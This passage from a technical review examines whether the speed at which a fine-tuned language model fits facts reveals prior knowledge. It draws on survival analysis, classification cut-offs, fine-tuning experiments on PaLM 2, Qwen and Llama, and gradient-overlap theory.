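Averaging over tokens can mislead even within the answer. Every code in the Human Phenotype Ontology begins with "HP:", which a model learns almost at once, so only the digits are informative. For tasks with a label on each token, Lago and colleagues average the probabilities. For "Hubbard County", averaging the earlier figures of 0.001 and 0.9 gives about 0.45, but the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.0009.

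### Survival analysis

In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's main experiment, the model still got 28 percent of the facts wrong after 20 epochs. Averaging only the fitted facts would leave out the slowest ones, and recording the rest as taking 20 epochs would make them look faster than they are. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi therefore use survival analysis, a set of methods best known from medical studies of how long patients live.

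Here the event is the first correct greedy answer. A fact is censored if its record ends before the event, so we know only that the event had not happened by the last check. S(t) is the probability that a fact is still unfitted after epoch t, and F(t) = 1 − S(t) is the probability that the model has fitted it by then. The hazard, h(t), is the probability that the model fits a fact at epoch t, given that it has not fitted that fact earlier.

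Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also report the slope of F(t), which they call velocity. Velocity can fall even when the hazard does not, because fewer facts remain to be fitted. If the model fits half of the remaining facts in every epoch, the hazard stays at 0.5, but the velocity falls from 50 percent of all facts in the first epoch to 25 percent in the second and 12.5 percent in the third.

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t) from incomplete records. For each epoch, let n be the number of unfitted facts still under observation and d the number of those that the model fits at that check. The estimate of S(t) is the product of (1 − d/n) over all epochs up to t.

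Suppose a model is fine-tuned on five invented facts for six epochs. It fits fact 1 at epoch 1, fact 2 at epoch 2 and fact 4 at epoch 4. Fact 3 is still unfitted at epoch 2, and a file error destroys its later records. Fact 5 is still unfitted at epoch 6.

| Epoch | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) | F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

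The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that the model has fitted 70 percent of such facts by epoch 4. Treating fact 3 as never fitted would give 60 percent, and leaving it out would give 75 percent. Kaplan–Meier includes fact 3 until its record ends, then assumes it would have followed the same pattern as the other facts that were still unfitted at that point. This is reasonable only if the loss of the record was unrelated to the fact's fitting speed. When every record runs to the end of training, F(t) is the fraction of facts fitted by time t.

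Facts that the model gets right before training are the clearest cases of earlier knowledge, so a study of whether speed reveals knowledge should report them separately or count them as fitted at epoch 0. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi instead censored them at epoch 0, which in effect removes them from the analysis. That makes sense in a study of how models acquire facts.

To compare kinds of facts, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi use a Cox model:

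h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can take any shape over training. Each x is a feature of the fact, such as 1 if it shows latent knowledge and 0 if it doesn't, and exp(β) is that feature's hazard ratio. The estimated hazard ratio for latent knowledge was 2.72, after adjusting for how common the terms and codes are. At any given moment, unfitted facts with latent knowledge would therefore become fitted at 2.72 times the rate of otherwise similar unfitted facts without it. This does not mean that they take 1/2.72 of the time to fit, or that an early fit makes earlier knowledge 2.72 times as likely.

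The Cox model assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant throughout training, but in this study it changed, so the reported ratio is an average over the run. One likely reason is that the easiest Known facts are fitted early, and those that remain may be little easier to fit than Unknown ones. If the ratio were, for example, 10 in the first two epochs and 1 after the tenth, an average would understate the early difference, which matters most for a fitting-speed test. Separate F(t) curves for Known and Unknown facts would show that difference directly.

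### From speed to a verdict

The simplest rule classifies a fact as already known if the model fitted it by a cut-off epoch, c. The hit rate is the share of Known facts that the rule classifies as known, and the false-alarm rate is the share of Unknown facts that it classifies as known. These rates are the values of F(c) for the Known and Unknown groups. Precision is the share of facts classified as known that are in the Known group.

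Fitting speed can be a poor test for single facts even when the hazard ratio seems large. If hazards were proportional, S(t) for Known facts would equal S(t) for Unknown facts raised to the power of the hazard ratio. With a ratio of 2.72, a cut-off that wrongly classed 10 percent of Unknown facts as known would correctly identify only 25 percent of Known ones. Identifying 80 percent with the same error rate would require a ratio of about 15. An early cut-off could do better if the ratio is highest at the start.

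The choice of measure can also matter a lot. Maini and colleagues tested several measures of learning for finding mislabelled photographs. They report the AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a random mislabelled photograph as harder than a random correctly labelled one. Guessing would score 0.5. Measures from ordinary training scored between 0.58 and 0.90.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all facts that the model already knew. For example, a hypothetical rule might label as known 80 percent of known facts and 10 percent of unknown ones. If 500 of 1,000 facts are known, the rule produces 400 true positives and 50 false positives, so its precision is 0.89. If only 80 are known, it produces 64 true positives and 92 false positives. Its precision is then 0.41, meaning that more than half of the facts it labels as known are new to the model.

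Both situations are realistic. About two thirds of Gekhman and colleagues' questions were Known, while the group averages in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study imply that the model had latent knowledge of about 8 percent of the phenotype terms. A stricter cut-off can help when known facts are rare. If it labelled 40 percent of known facts and 1 percent of unknown ones as known, precision at the 8 percent base rate would rise to 0.78. It would also miss 60 percent of the facts the model knew.

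Someone who knows a rule's hit rate, H, and false-alarm rate, A, can estimate the base rate for unlabelled facts from the same run. If the rule flags a share q of them, the estimate is (q − A)/(H − A). If the first rule flagged 15.6 percent, for example, the estimate would be 0.056/0.70, or 8 percent. This assumes that the labelled and unlabelled facts are otherwise alike.

Speeds and cut-offs from one run do not carry over to another, even if only the adapter or the mix of examples has changed. Researchers therefore need to include labelled examples in the same training set as the examples they want to judge.

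Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, faced a similar problem with photographs. They measured how far the model's score for a photograph's assigned label exceeded its score for the best alternative, averaged over training. In a noisy version of CIFAR-10, most photographs with negative values were mislabelled. In CIFAR-100, which has more categories, up to 40 percent of the correctly labelled photographs also had negative values, so zero would have been a bad cut-off. They therefore moved some photographs into an invented category, where their labels were certain to be wrong, and used the 99th percentile of those photographs' values as the cut-off for that run.

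Researchers could set the cut-off by adding invented facts to the fine-tuning data and choosing a speed that only 5 percent of them exceed. This controls false alarms, where a new fact is classed as known, only if the model fits invented facts about as fast as real new ones. Using labelled real facts avoids that assumption, although the labels may be wrong. Researchers will need some labelled Known facts anyway to estimate the hit rate, which is the share of Known facts that the cut-off identifies. They should choose the cut-off on half of the labelled examples and test it on the other half, because a cut-off tends to perform better on the examples used to choose it than on new ones.

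The labelled set also has to be fairly large. If 10 out of 100 Unknown examples beat the cut-off, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 5.5 and 17.4 percent. At a base rate of 8 percent and a hit rate of 80 percent, precision could then be between 0.29 and 0.56. With 100 out of 1,000, the range for precision narrows to 0.37–0.46.

Even with a good cut-off, whether a fact counts as already known may change if the researchers repeat the run with a different random order. Swayamdipta and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 or higher between runs for confidence and variability, so the scores of single examples can still differ from run to run. Toneva and colleagues found that the correlation for forgetting events was 0.89 between single runs and 0.98 between totals from two sets of five runs. Averaging speeds over several runs should make the results for individual facts more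 consistent too, but it multiplies the compute needed for training.

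## What the experiments found

Three groups of researchers have recorded how quickly a language model fits facts it already knew and facts it did not. Their records bear directly on whether fitting speed reveals earlier knowledge, although none of the groups set out to test this. Two wanted to know why fine-tuning can make a model less accurate, and the third wanted to know which facts fine-tuning can teach efficiently.

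### Known examples come first

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it hallucinate, which here means answering factual questions incorrectly. They took training questions of twelve types from EntityQuestions and made several training sets of the same size with different shares of Unknown examples. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 separately on each set for 50 epochs and tracked its accuracy on a development set, a separate group of questions that researchers use to decide when to stop training.

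When half of the training examples were Unknown, the model fitted the Known half much sooner. Accuracy on the development set usually peaked between epochs 5 and 10. By then the model had fitted most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had fitted both groups completely.

"Most" and "few" could each describe a wide range of proportions. The researchers published the curves as graphs of group averages, without a speed for each example. If the model had fitted 80 percent of the Known half and 10 percent of the Unknown half at the peak, 89 percent of the fitted examples would be Known. With 60 and 25 percent, the figure would be 71 percent. The results also come from a single model, which Gekhman and colleagues list as a limitation.

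Kaplan and colleagues have since found the same order in three open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown examples. The questions were about four things: the country a place is in, the capital of a place, the language of a work, and the country a work comes from.

The smallest model learned to answer nearly all the HighlyKnown questions in the first one or two epochs, and its accuracy on the Unknown questions rose after that. By the end of training it answered 99.0 percent of the HighlyKnown questions and 94.6 percent of the Unknown ones. The two larger models learned in the same order, but they took a few epochs to learn the HighlyKnown questions.

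During the first stage, the smallest model also reached 93 percent accuracy on a separate set of HighlyKnown questions that were not in its training data. It could not have learned those answers from the fine-tuning, so most of the early improvement must have come from learning how to respond to questions of this kind rather than from seeing the answers to particular questions. This is good evidence that the early fits were elicitation.

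It is a weaker test of the speed method, because anyone could have identified the HighlyKnown facts by asking the model before training.

The type of question may also have contributed to the gap. In the development data, 36 percent of the questions about capitals were Unknown, compared with 8 to 11 percent for the other three types. An Unknown group drawn from this data will contain more questions about capitals than a HighlyKnown group, and a model might fit those questions more slowly for reasons unrelated to whether it knows the answers.

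The two studies found the same order, but their results give little indication of how many epochs a Known fact should take. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 16, so each epoch had 1,000 updates, about as many as 21 epochs of the PaLM experiment. Their learning rate was also five times as high, and they chose it partly based on how long the model took to learn Unknown facts. The smallest model learned more slowly with LoRA adapters of rank 16 and 64 than with full fine-tuning, but it still eventually fit about 95 percent of the Unknown examples.

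### Training only part of the model

The gap between Known and Unknown examples became much larger when Kaplan and colleagues restricted which parameters could change. Each layer of these models has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, for example from the name of a town to the place where the answer begins. The feed-forward part then processes the information at each token separately. The researchers trained some parts of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and froze the rest, with these results at the end of training:

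| Parameters trained | Unknown examples correct | HighlyKnown examples correct | HighlyKnown questions outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Feed-forward input matrices only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward output matrix only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model fitted almost all the HighlyKnown examples and almost none of the Unknown ones. The two groups now differed in whether the model fitted them at all, not just in how fast. Training any one of the four attention matrices gave similar results, and the model got about 0.5 percent of Unknown examples and 91 to 94 percent of HighlyKnown examples right.

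A test that classifies a fact as already known if the model fits it with attention-only training would have a hit rate of 94.6 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1.0 percent. Even if the model knew only 8 percent of the facts beforehand, about 89 percent of those it fitted would be ones it knew. This test would also not require choosing a cut-off epoch, the part of the fitting-speed test that transfers worst between runs.

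The result evidently depends more on which parameters are trained than on how many. Going by the published dimensions of Qwen 2.5-1.5B, its attention matrices hold about 154 million parameters, while a rank-16 adapter on every layer has about 18 million. Yet the model fit about 95 percent of the Unknown examples when the adapter was trained and 1 percent when the attention matrices were. Kane and colleagues' test for hidden behaviours also depended on restricting what could change, but they limited the share of parameters.

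Attention-only training worked less well in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. When the whole attention part was trained, these models still learned enough new facts to damage their knowledge of old ones. Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single attention matrix to prevent this. A researcher who wanted to use the method as a test would therefore first need to find the right restriction for each model, using examples with known labels.

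The other reason is that the 94.6 percent hit rate covers only HighlyKnown facts. A restriction that stops the model from storing new facts may also stop it from strengthening weak ones. If so, the model would fail to fit a WeaklyKnown fact, and the test would classify that fact as new. Adding the middle categories to the attention-only training set could settle this fairly easily.

### Facts the model could almost recall

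Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi studied these harder cases by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology. They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for 20 epochs. Each epoch included five wordings of the question for each term, which made 125 updates with batches of 32.

Before training, the model's greedy answer was correct for only 22 of the 800 terms. The speed comparison excludes those 22, so the model initially answered even the facts with latent knowledge incorrectly. Any difference in fitting speed between the facts with latent knowledge and the rest reflects more than the model learning the answer format.

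The model took 2.9 epochs on average to fit facts with latent knowledge and 11.4 to fit the others. Among the facts with latent knowledge, those the model got right in at least 10 percent of samples took 1.0 epoch, and those it got right less often took 3.4. This graded relationship is harder to attribute to chance or to a quirk in the labels than a single difference between two groups.

The model fitted facts with latent knowledge fastest around epoch 2, when it was adding 21.1 percent of the group per epoch, and it had stopped adding any by epoch 10. It fitted the other facts more slowly, reaching a peak of 9.7 percent per epoch around epoch 4, and was still adding some at epoch 20. By epoch 20, it had fitted 98.4 percent of the facts with latent knowledge and 69.7 percent of the rest.

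The averages overstate the difference between the groups among the facts the model learned. About 30 percent of the facts without latent knowledge were still unfitted when training ended. A mean from a survival curve cut off at epoch 20 normally counts each of these as 20 epochs. If the average of 11.4 was calculated this way, the facts the model did learn took about 7.7 epochs on average.

The paper reports some figures inconsistently. Its discussion gives the final accuracies as 100 and 60 percent instead of 98.4 and 69.7 percent. The 98.4 and 69.7 figures fit the rest of the data better, because the model learned 71.9 percent of all the facts and had latent knowledge of only about 8 percent. With accuracies of 100 and 60 percent, the overall figure would have been about 63 percent. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge is also 2.6 in the text but 2.72 in the results table, though this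 difference hardly matters for an average over the whole run.

The other results from their Cox model complicate the picture:

| Feature of the fact | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge (present or absent) | 2.72 | 1.98–3.73 |
| Number of disease annotations | 2.42 | 2.06–2.85 |
| Frequency of the code in medical articles | 1.44 | 1.08–1.93 |
| Frequency of the term in medical articles | 0.96 | 0.89–1.04 |

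Disease annotations are entries in a curated database that link a term to a disease, so a term's annotation count roughly indicates how much experts have written about it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's ranking of latent knowledge as the strongest predictor depends on the units. The ratio for latent knowledge compares having it with not having it, while the ratios for the other features are for a difference of one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale). The ratio for annotation count is 2.42, so two terms whose counts differ by two standard deviations would have a ratio of 2.42², or about 5.9. A difference of 1.13 standard deviations would match the effect of latent knowledge.

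The annotation result could count for or against the speed test. Terms with many annotations probably appeared more often in the pretraining text, so the model may have partly learned their codes even though fifty samples did not show it. In that case, fitting speed would be detecting knowledge that sampling missed, which is the most useful thing the test could do. Alternatively, the model may have known more about the terms themselves, or about similar codes, which made the new links easier to learn. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

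Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used only one learning rate, one batch size and one adapter. They note that other work suggests training for up to 100 epochs may teach a model nearly all such codes under some conditions. The 30 percent still unfitted at epoch 20 were therefore slow to fit, and there is no reason to call them unlearnable.

### Learning new facts can damage old ones

The order in which a model fits examples also has a practical consequence. In the PaLM experiment, training past the peak in development accuracy meant fitting the Unknown examples, and accuracy fell as the model did so. Gekhman and colleagues described the relationship with a linear regression on results from all their training sets and epochs:

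accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (fitted Known examples / all training examples) + β₂ × (fitted Unknown examples / all training examples)

The estimates were 7.3 for β₁ and −8.3 for β₂, and the equation explained 86 percent of the variation in accuracy on test questions outside the training set (R² = 0.86). In a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, fitting all the Known examples would be associated with a gain of about 3.7 percentage points in accuracy, and then fitting all the Unknown examples with a loss of about 4.2 points.

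Unknown examples seem to do little harm until the model fits them. When Gekhman and colleagues removed them from the training set, accuracy barely changed if training stopped at the best epoch, but it improved if training ran for all 50 epochs. Stopping early has much the same effect as removing the Unknown examples, because the model has not yet fitted most of them.

They also trained models on one category at a time and tested them on HighlyKnown questions from outside the training set. Accuracy on these questions fell from 95.6 percent at the best epoch to 55.8 percent after 50 epochs when models were trained only on Unknown examples, and from 95.0 to 73.5 percent when they were trained only on WeaklyKnown examples. It fell by less than one point with HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown examples. Although WeaklyKnown facts are classed as Known, the effect of training on them was closer to that of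 training on Unknown facts than to that of training on the other Known categories. The finding that models fit the Known group early may therefore not apply equally to WeaklyKnown examples.

Because the model fits Unknown examples late, a regression alone can't separate the effect of fitting new facts from any damage caused by long training itself. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same models on HighlyKnown examples alone and found that long training was not enough to cause the damage. In the smallest model, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions outside the training set stayed at about 96 percent without Unknown examples, but fell from a peak of 93 percent to 78 percent with them. In the larger models, it ended at 95 to 97 percent without Unknown examples and about 85 to 86 percent with them.

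In the partial training runs in the table above, the model also generally lost more old facts when it learned more Unknown ones. Kaplan and colleagues say this relationship held for every combination of parameters they tried. That slightly overstates the result, because training the whole attention part preserved more old facts than training any one of its matrices, even though the model also learned slightly more new ones. These differences are small, and the overall trend is clear.

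Accuracy fell more on less secure facts. On MaybeKnown questions outside the training set, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about 64 to 43 percent during training on the mixed set, and the larger models' accuracy fell by 18 to 19 points. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions was 15 to 17 percent at the start and about 14 percent after mixed training, but only 4 to 5 percent after training on HighlyKnown examples alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts strengthens a way of answering that does not retrieve weakly known ones. If this is right, training that mostly elicits knowledge can make a model less likely to state a fact it holds.

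Such losses can affect the record of fitting speed itself, since a model might fit a Known example and later forget it. Repetition during training partly protects against this. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi followed 43 facts from another medical list, the Gene Ontology, that their model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. It got 24 of them wrong at some point in the next 20 epochs. It lost facts in the training set at about a tenth the rate of facts outside it.

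Other researchers looked for the same effect in a more artificial setting. They trained a model from scratch on facts about invented people, so they knew exactly what it had read, and then fine-tuned it on facts about people it had never encountered. The model was slow to learn the new facts and soon began to forget the old ones. The Qwen and Llama models forgot old facts as they fitted new ones, but the early forgetting here suggests that this timing may not hold in general.

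The distribution of new facts across a training set may matter as well as their number. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) separates kinds of knowledge that earlier experiments had mixed together in training. Models became especially prone to errors when every training example of a particular kind was new to them, which mattered more than the overall share of new facts. The errors also spread to other tasks, but adding a few known facts late in training reduced them. Two training sets in which half the facts are Unknown could therefore have quite different effects, depending on whether the new facts are spread across all types of question or concentrated in one.

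Some evidence suggests that the effect extends to ordinary fine-tuning data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on factual questions outside the training set rose from 82.1 to 86.9 percent by the third epoch, then fell to 79.5 percent by the fifth. The test had only 229 questions, so each question accounted for about 0.4 percentage points.

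A model can also learn new facts without much of this damage. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of a saved copy. The quantity to minimize becomes

L = L(task) + λ × L(distillation)

where L(task) is the usual loss on the target answers, L(distillation) measures the difference from the saved copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They first trained the model for one epoch on HighlyKnown examples, saved the copy, and then trained on the mixed set. With λ = 1, the model ended at 93.4 percent on the Unknown examples and 90.8 percent on the HighlyKnown questions outside the training set, compared with 94.6 and 78.0 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. So a rise in errors on old facts is not a dependable sign that a model has taken in new ones.

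The same method shows how much speed depends on the training procedure, even when the facts and the original model stay the same. When Kaplan and colleagues raised λ to 1.5, the model took considerably longer to learn the Unknown facts. It also learned them much more slowly when the saved copy was the original model, before any training on the question format.

### From speed back to knowledge

The three main studies differ in almost everything except the order in which models fit the two groups:

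| | Gekhman and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues | Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | PaLM 2 | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Training facts | 6,142 questions of 12 types | 16,000 questions of 4 types | 800 medical terms and codes |
| Groups compared | Known and Unknown | HighlyKnown and Unknown | With and without latent knowledge |
| Parameters trained | All | All, selected parts or LoRA | LoRA |
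| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 at the start |
| Updates per epoch | About 48 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Faster group | Mostly fitted by epochs 5–10 | Nearly all fitted by epochs 1–2 (1.5B model) | 2.9 epochs on average |
| Slower group | Few fitted by epochs 5–10, all by epoch 50 | Rises after epochs 1–2, about 95% at the end (1.5B model) | 11.4 epochs on average, 70% fitted by epoch 20 |

Because the experiments agree across such different set-ups, earlier knowledge very likely predicts fitting speed. The speed test, however, infers earlier knowledge from an early fit, and that inference can fail even when earlier knowledge strongly predicts fitting speed.

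In the medical codes, for example, the model had latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 800 facts. It learned the other 740 or so fastest around epoch 4, when it was fitting 9.7 percent of them per epoch. That is about 70 facts, more than the total number with latent knowledge. It learned the facts with latent knowledge fastest around epoch 2, at about 13 per epoch. If it was then learning the larger group at even a quarter of its later peak speed, it was also fitting about 18 facts per epoch for which the samples had shown no knowledge.

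By epoch 20 the model had learned about 575 facts, but it had shown latent knowledge of only about one in nine of them beforehand. Treating every fitted fact as previously known would therefore have been wrong for most of them, at least according to the labels. An earlier cut-off would do better only if it fell within the first epoch or two, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi checked the model just once per epoch.

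In the PaLM experiment, the reverse prediction would have worked better. Half of the examples in the training set described above were Known, and the model had fitted few of the Unknown ones by the best epoch, so most of the examples it fitted early must have been Known. The Qwen result is stronger, but it leaves out the middle categories, which held 38 percent of the questions in Kaplan and colleagues' development data. None of the three studies reports how much the fitting speeds of individual middle-category facts overlap with those of Unknown facts.

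## Why known examples are fitted faster

A model could fit a Known example sooner because the right answer may start with a higher probability, or because each update may raise that probability more. The starting probability is easy to measure before training, so if it fully explains the faster fitting, there is no need to record speed.

### The head start

The simplest case has one training example and two possible answers, the right one and a rival. A language model gives each candidate a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let the margin, z, be the right answer's logit minus the rival's. The probability of the right answer is

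p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and above 0 greedy decoding gives the right one. The loss is −log σ(z), and its slope is −(1 − σ(z)), so the push on the margin is proportional to the probability that remains on the wrong answer. If training moves in very small steps (gradient flow), then

dz/dt = c(1 − σ(z))

The constant c is the rate. It depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the margin responds to changes in the parameters. Since 1 − σ(z) equals 1/(1 + e^z), the equation rearranges to (1 + e^z) dz = c dt. Integrating from the starting margin z₀ up to 0 gives the time needed to reach p = 0.5:

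T = (−z₀ + 1 − e^(z₀)) / c

An answer that starts at a probability of 0.1 has z₀ = −2.20 and takes 3.09/c, while one that starts at 0.0001 has z₀ = −9.21 and takes 10.21/c. The second answer starts out a thousand times less probable but takes only 3.3 times as long. While nearly all the probability is on the wrong answer, the push hardly changes and the margin climbs steadily, so each tenfold drop in starting probability adds about 2.3/c.

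This compression makes the speed test less reliable. In 170 samples, the model would almost certainly produce the first answer and would have a 98 percent chance of never producing the second. Yet an unrelated difference in c of little more than threefold would cancel the gap in their fitting speeds.

The formula comes close to the averages that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured for medical codes: 1.0, 3.4 and 11.4 epochs for facts with high, moderate and no latent knowledge. They report starting probabilities only in bands, but if the typical values were 0.3, 0.03 and 1 in 18,961 (the chance of guessing a code at random), the predicted times are in the ratio 1 to 3.1 to 7.6. The measured 11.4 is higher, but the average for the facts that the model did fit was probably about 7.7. The match depends on these assumed starting values, and real codes have several tokens. Still, differences in starting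 probability alone could plausibly account for most of the difference between the groups.

If every example had the same c, fitting speed would depend only on the starting probability. One forward pass before training, which means running the model once on the question and target answer and reading off the probability of each answer token, would then provide as much information as fitting speed. It would also be more precise than an epoch number, and unlike sampling, it measures a probability of 0.0001 as easily as one of 0.1.

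Real questions have many possible answers, so the forward pass should also record the most likely wrong answer and its probability. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.005. If 199 other answers are equally likely, a tiny increase makes the right answer the most likely one. If one wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, the log-probability margin is −5.2 and the model needs much more training, even though the starting loss is the same in both cases.

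### The faster rate

Each update changes the answers to other questions too. For many examples trained together, the equation becomes

dz_i/dt = η Σ_j K_ij (1 − σ(z_j))

Here η is the learning rate and K_ij is the overlap between the gradients of examples i and j. The gradient of an example lists how much its margin would change for a small change in each parameter, and K_ij is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two such lists. K_ij is positive if a small training step on one example that raises its margin also raises the other's, negative if it lowers the other's, and zero if it has no net effect on the other's. K_ii, the overlap of an example with itself, is the squared length of its gradient, so for a single example c = ηK_ii.

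Even a small overlap between examples can matter in a large training set. Suppose 1,000 examples have the same starting probability, K_ii = 1 and a mutual overlap of 0.01. Each example gets a push of 1 from its own updates and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 from updates on the others, so it moves about eleven times as fast as an otherwise identical isolated fact, which has an overlap of zero.

If the 1,000 examples start at 0.1, they reach even odds after 0.28/η, while an isolated fact that starts at 0.0001 takes 10.21/η. The gap is now 36-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Examples that start at a lower probability can also be fitted first. If all 1,000 start at 0.0001, they take 0.93/η, while an isolated fact that starts at 0.1 takes 3.09/η. In a case like that, fitting speed would give information that the starting probability does not.

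Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the general version for many possible answers. After one small update on example u, the change in the model's log-probabilities on example o is approximately

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

G is the model's current probabilities on u minus the target, so it shrinks as the model learns the answer. K is the gradient overlap, now a matrix with an entry for each pair of possible answers. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. With two possible answers, this reduces to the equation above.

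Overlap does not always help. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Ren and Sutherland found that training a network on 4s also made it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4. They hypothesize that a fine-tuned language model may similarly answer one question with a fact it learned for another. Their paper does not compare Known and Unknown examples.

The calculations above also treat K as fixed throughout training. The main support for this comes from Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022). In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, they tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved as if K were fixed when they posed the task as filling in a missing word. They focused mainly on training with very few examples. Fitting thousands of new facts over dozens of epochs changes a model more, so the approximation is less reliable there.

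### What known examples may share

Known examples may overlap because they all teach the model to respond to this kind of question by retrieving what it has stored about the subject and giving it as a short answer. Fitting a new fact also requires a change specific to that fact, to link the subject to the answer.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, offer a theory of how such a lesson might work. They analyse a transformer with a single attention layer, which answers by combining information from the subject's name with information from the wording of the question. They define the salience of a fact with subject s, relation r and answer a as

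S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

where φ turns a token into a vector and the matrix W_V determines what the model adds to its output when it attends to that token. Salience is thus the score that the name alone gives to the right answer. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it grows at least in proportion to the number of times the fact appeared in pretraining.

Their dataset includes two actors, the well-known Vanessa Angel and the obscure Edwin Wallock. Suppose the only possible occupations are actor and lawyer, and the wording "What is …'s occupation?" favours actor by 1 point. Angel's name favours actor by 4 points and Wallock's by only 0.2 (these scores are invented). If the model puts a share *w* of its attention on the name, the margin is

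z = w × (margin from the name) + (1 − w) × (margin from the wording)

Increasing *w* raises Angel's margin at a rate of 4 − 1 = 3 and lowers Wallock's at a rate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Training on Angel therefore makes the model attend more to names, and training on Wallock makes it attend less. Ghosal and colleagues prove that either change carries over to every subject in questions of the same type.

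The same rates determine the sign of the gradient overlap, because the part of K_ij that comes from this shared attention setting is proportional to the product of the two examples' rates. For Angel and Wallock the product is 3 × (−0.8) = −2.4, so through this setting, training on either one slows the fitting of the other. A third example might be a famous lawyer whose name favours lawyer by 4 points, while the wording counts against that answer by 1 point. The rate is then 4 − (−1) = 5, and the product with Angel's rate is +15. Training on one well-stored fact can therefore speed up the fitting of another, even when their answers differ, because more attention to the name helps both.

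Ghosal and colleagues tested the theory on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They built two training sets in which the answer was always "USA", "soccer" or "actor", one about popular subjects and the other about obscure ones. They then tested on questions with other answers, so that repeating a common training answer would not help. The model trained on popular subjects got 44.5 percent right, compared with 37.4 percent for the one trained on obscure subjects, and it attended more to the subject's name. The experiment did not measure how quickly individual examples were fitted, so the claim that the same mechanism makes a model fit well-stored examples faster is an inference from the one-layer theory.

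Kaplan and colleagues ran the closest test of the shared-lesson idea. When they trained only the attention layers, the model fitted 95 percent of the HighlyKnown examples but only 1 percent of the Unknown ones. This suggests that changing how the model moves information around is enough to fit known facts, while new ones need something more. Training only the feed-forward layers also fitted nearly all the HighlyKnown examples, so the lesson does not have to be stored in attention.

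Kaplan and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning on invented places changed the model's internal representations of real places outside the training set. Within the first epoch, the representations changed by about 5 percent (measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity), whether the invented places had realistic names or random identifiers. With random identifiers, the representations changed no further, although the model went on to learn every new fact. With realistic names, the change grew to about 11 percent. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the first 5 percent to learning the format of the task. That fits the idea that the model first learns something common to all examples, although the similar size of the early changes doesn't show that the model learned the same thing in both cases.

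*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, a 2025 conference paper, similarly proposes that some components of the model store the facts from fine-tuning as weight changes, while others query the stored facts and process the results.

### Why new facts are slow

Theories of fact learning often assume that a model's internal representations of separate facts barely overlap. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) treats them as nearly orthogonal and cites several earlier studies of real models in support.

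Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, allow for some overlap. In their simplified model, the representation of each fact's subject, called its key, is

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The keys of all facts share the direction μ, each key also has its own random direction e_i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Two different keys overlap by about α, and each key overlaps with itself by 1. When the model trains on n new facts together, the shared part of their errors affects every fact with weight α, while the part specific to one fact affects that fact with weight only 1/n. With α = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the shared part has ten times the weight, by the same arithmetic as in the elevenfold example.

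New facts therefore also have something in common that the model can learn. If all their answers are cities, the model can quickly learn to reply with a city, and the errors the facts share soon disappear. It then has to link each subject to its own city, and this is slow. On this account, new facts are slow to learn because learning one helps little with the others, so a set with more in common should be easier to learn.

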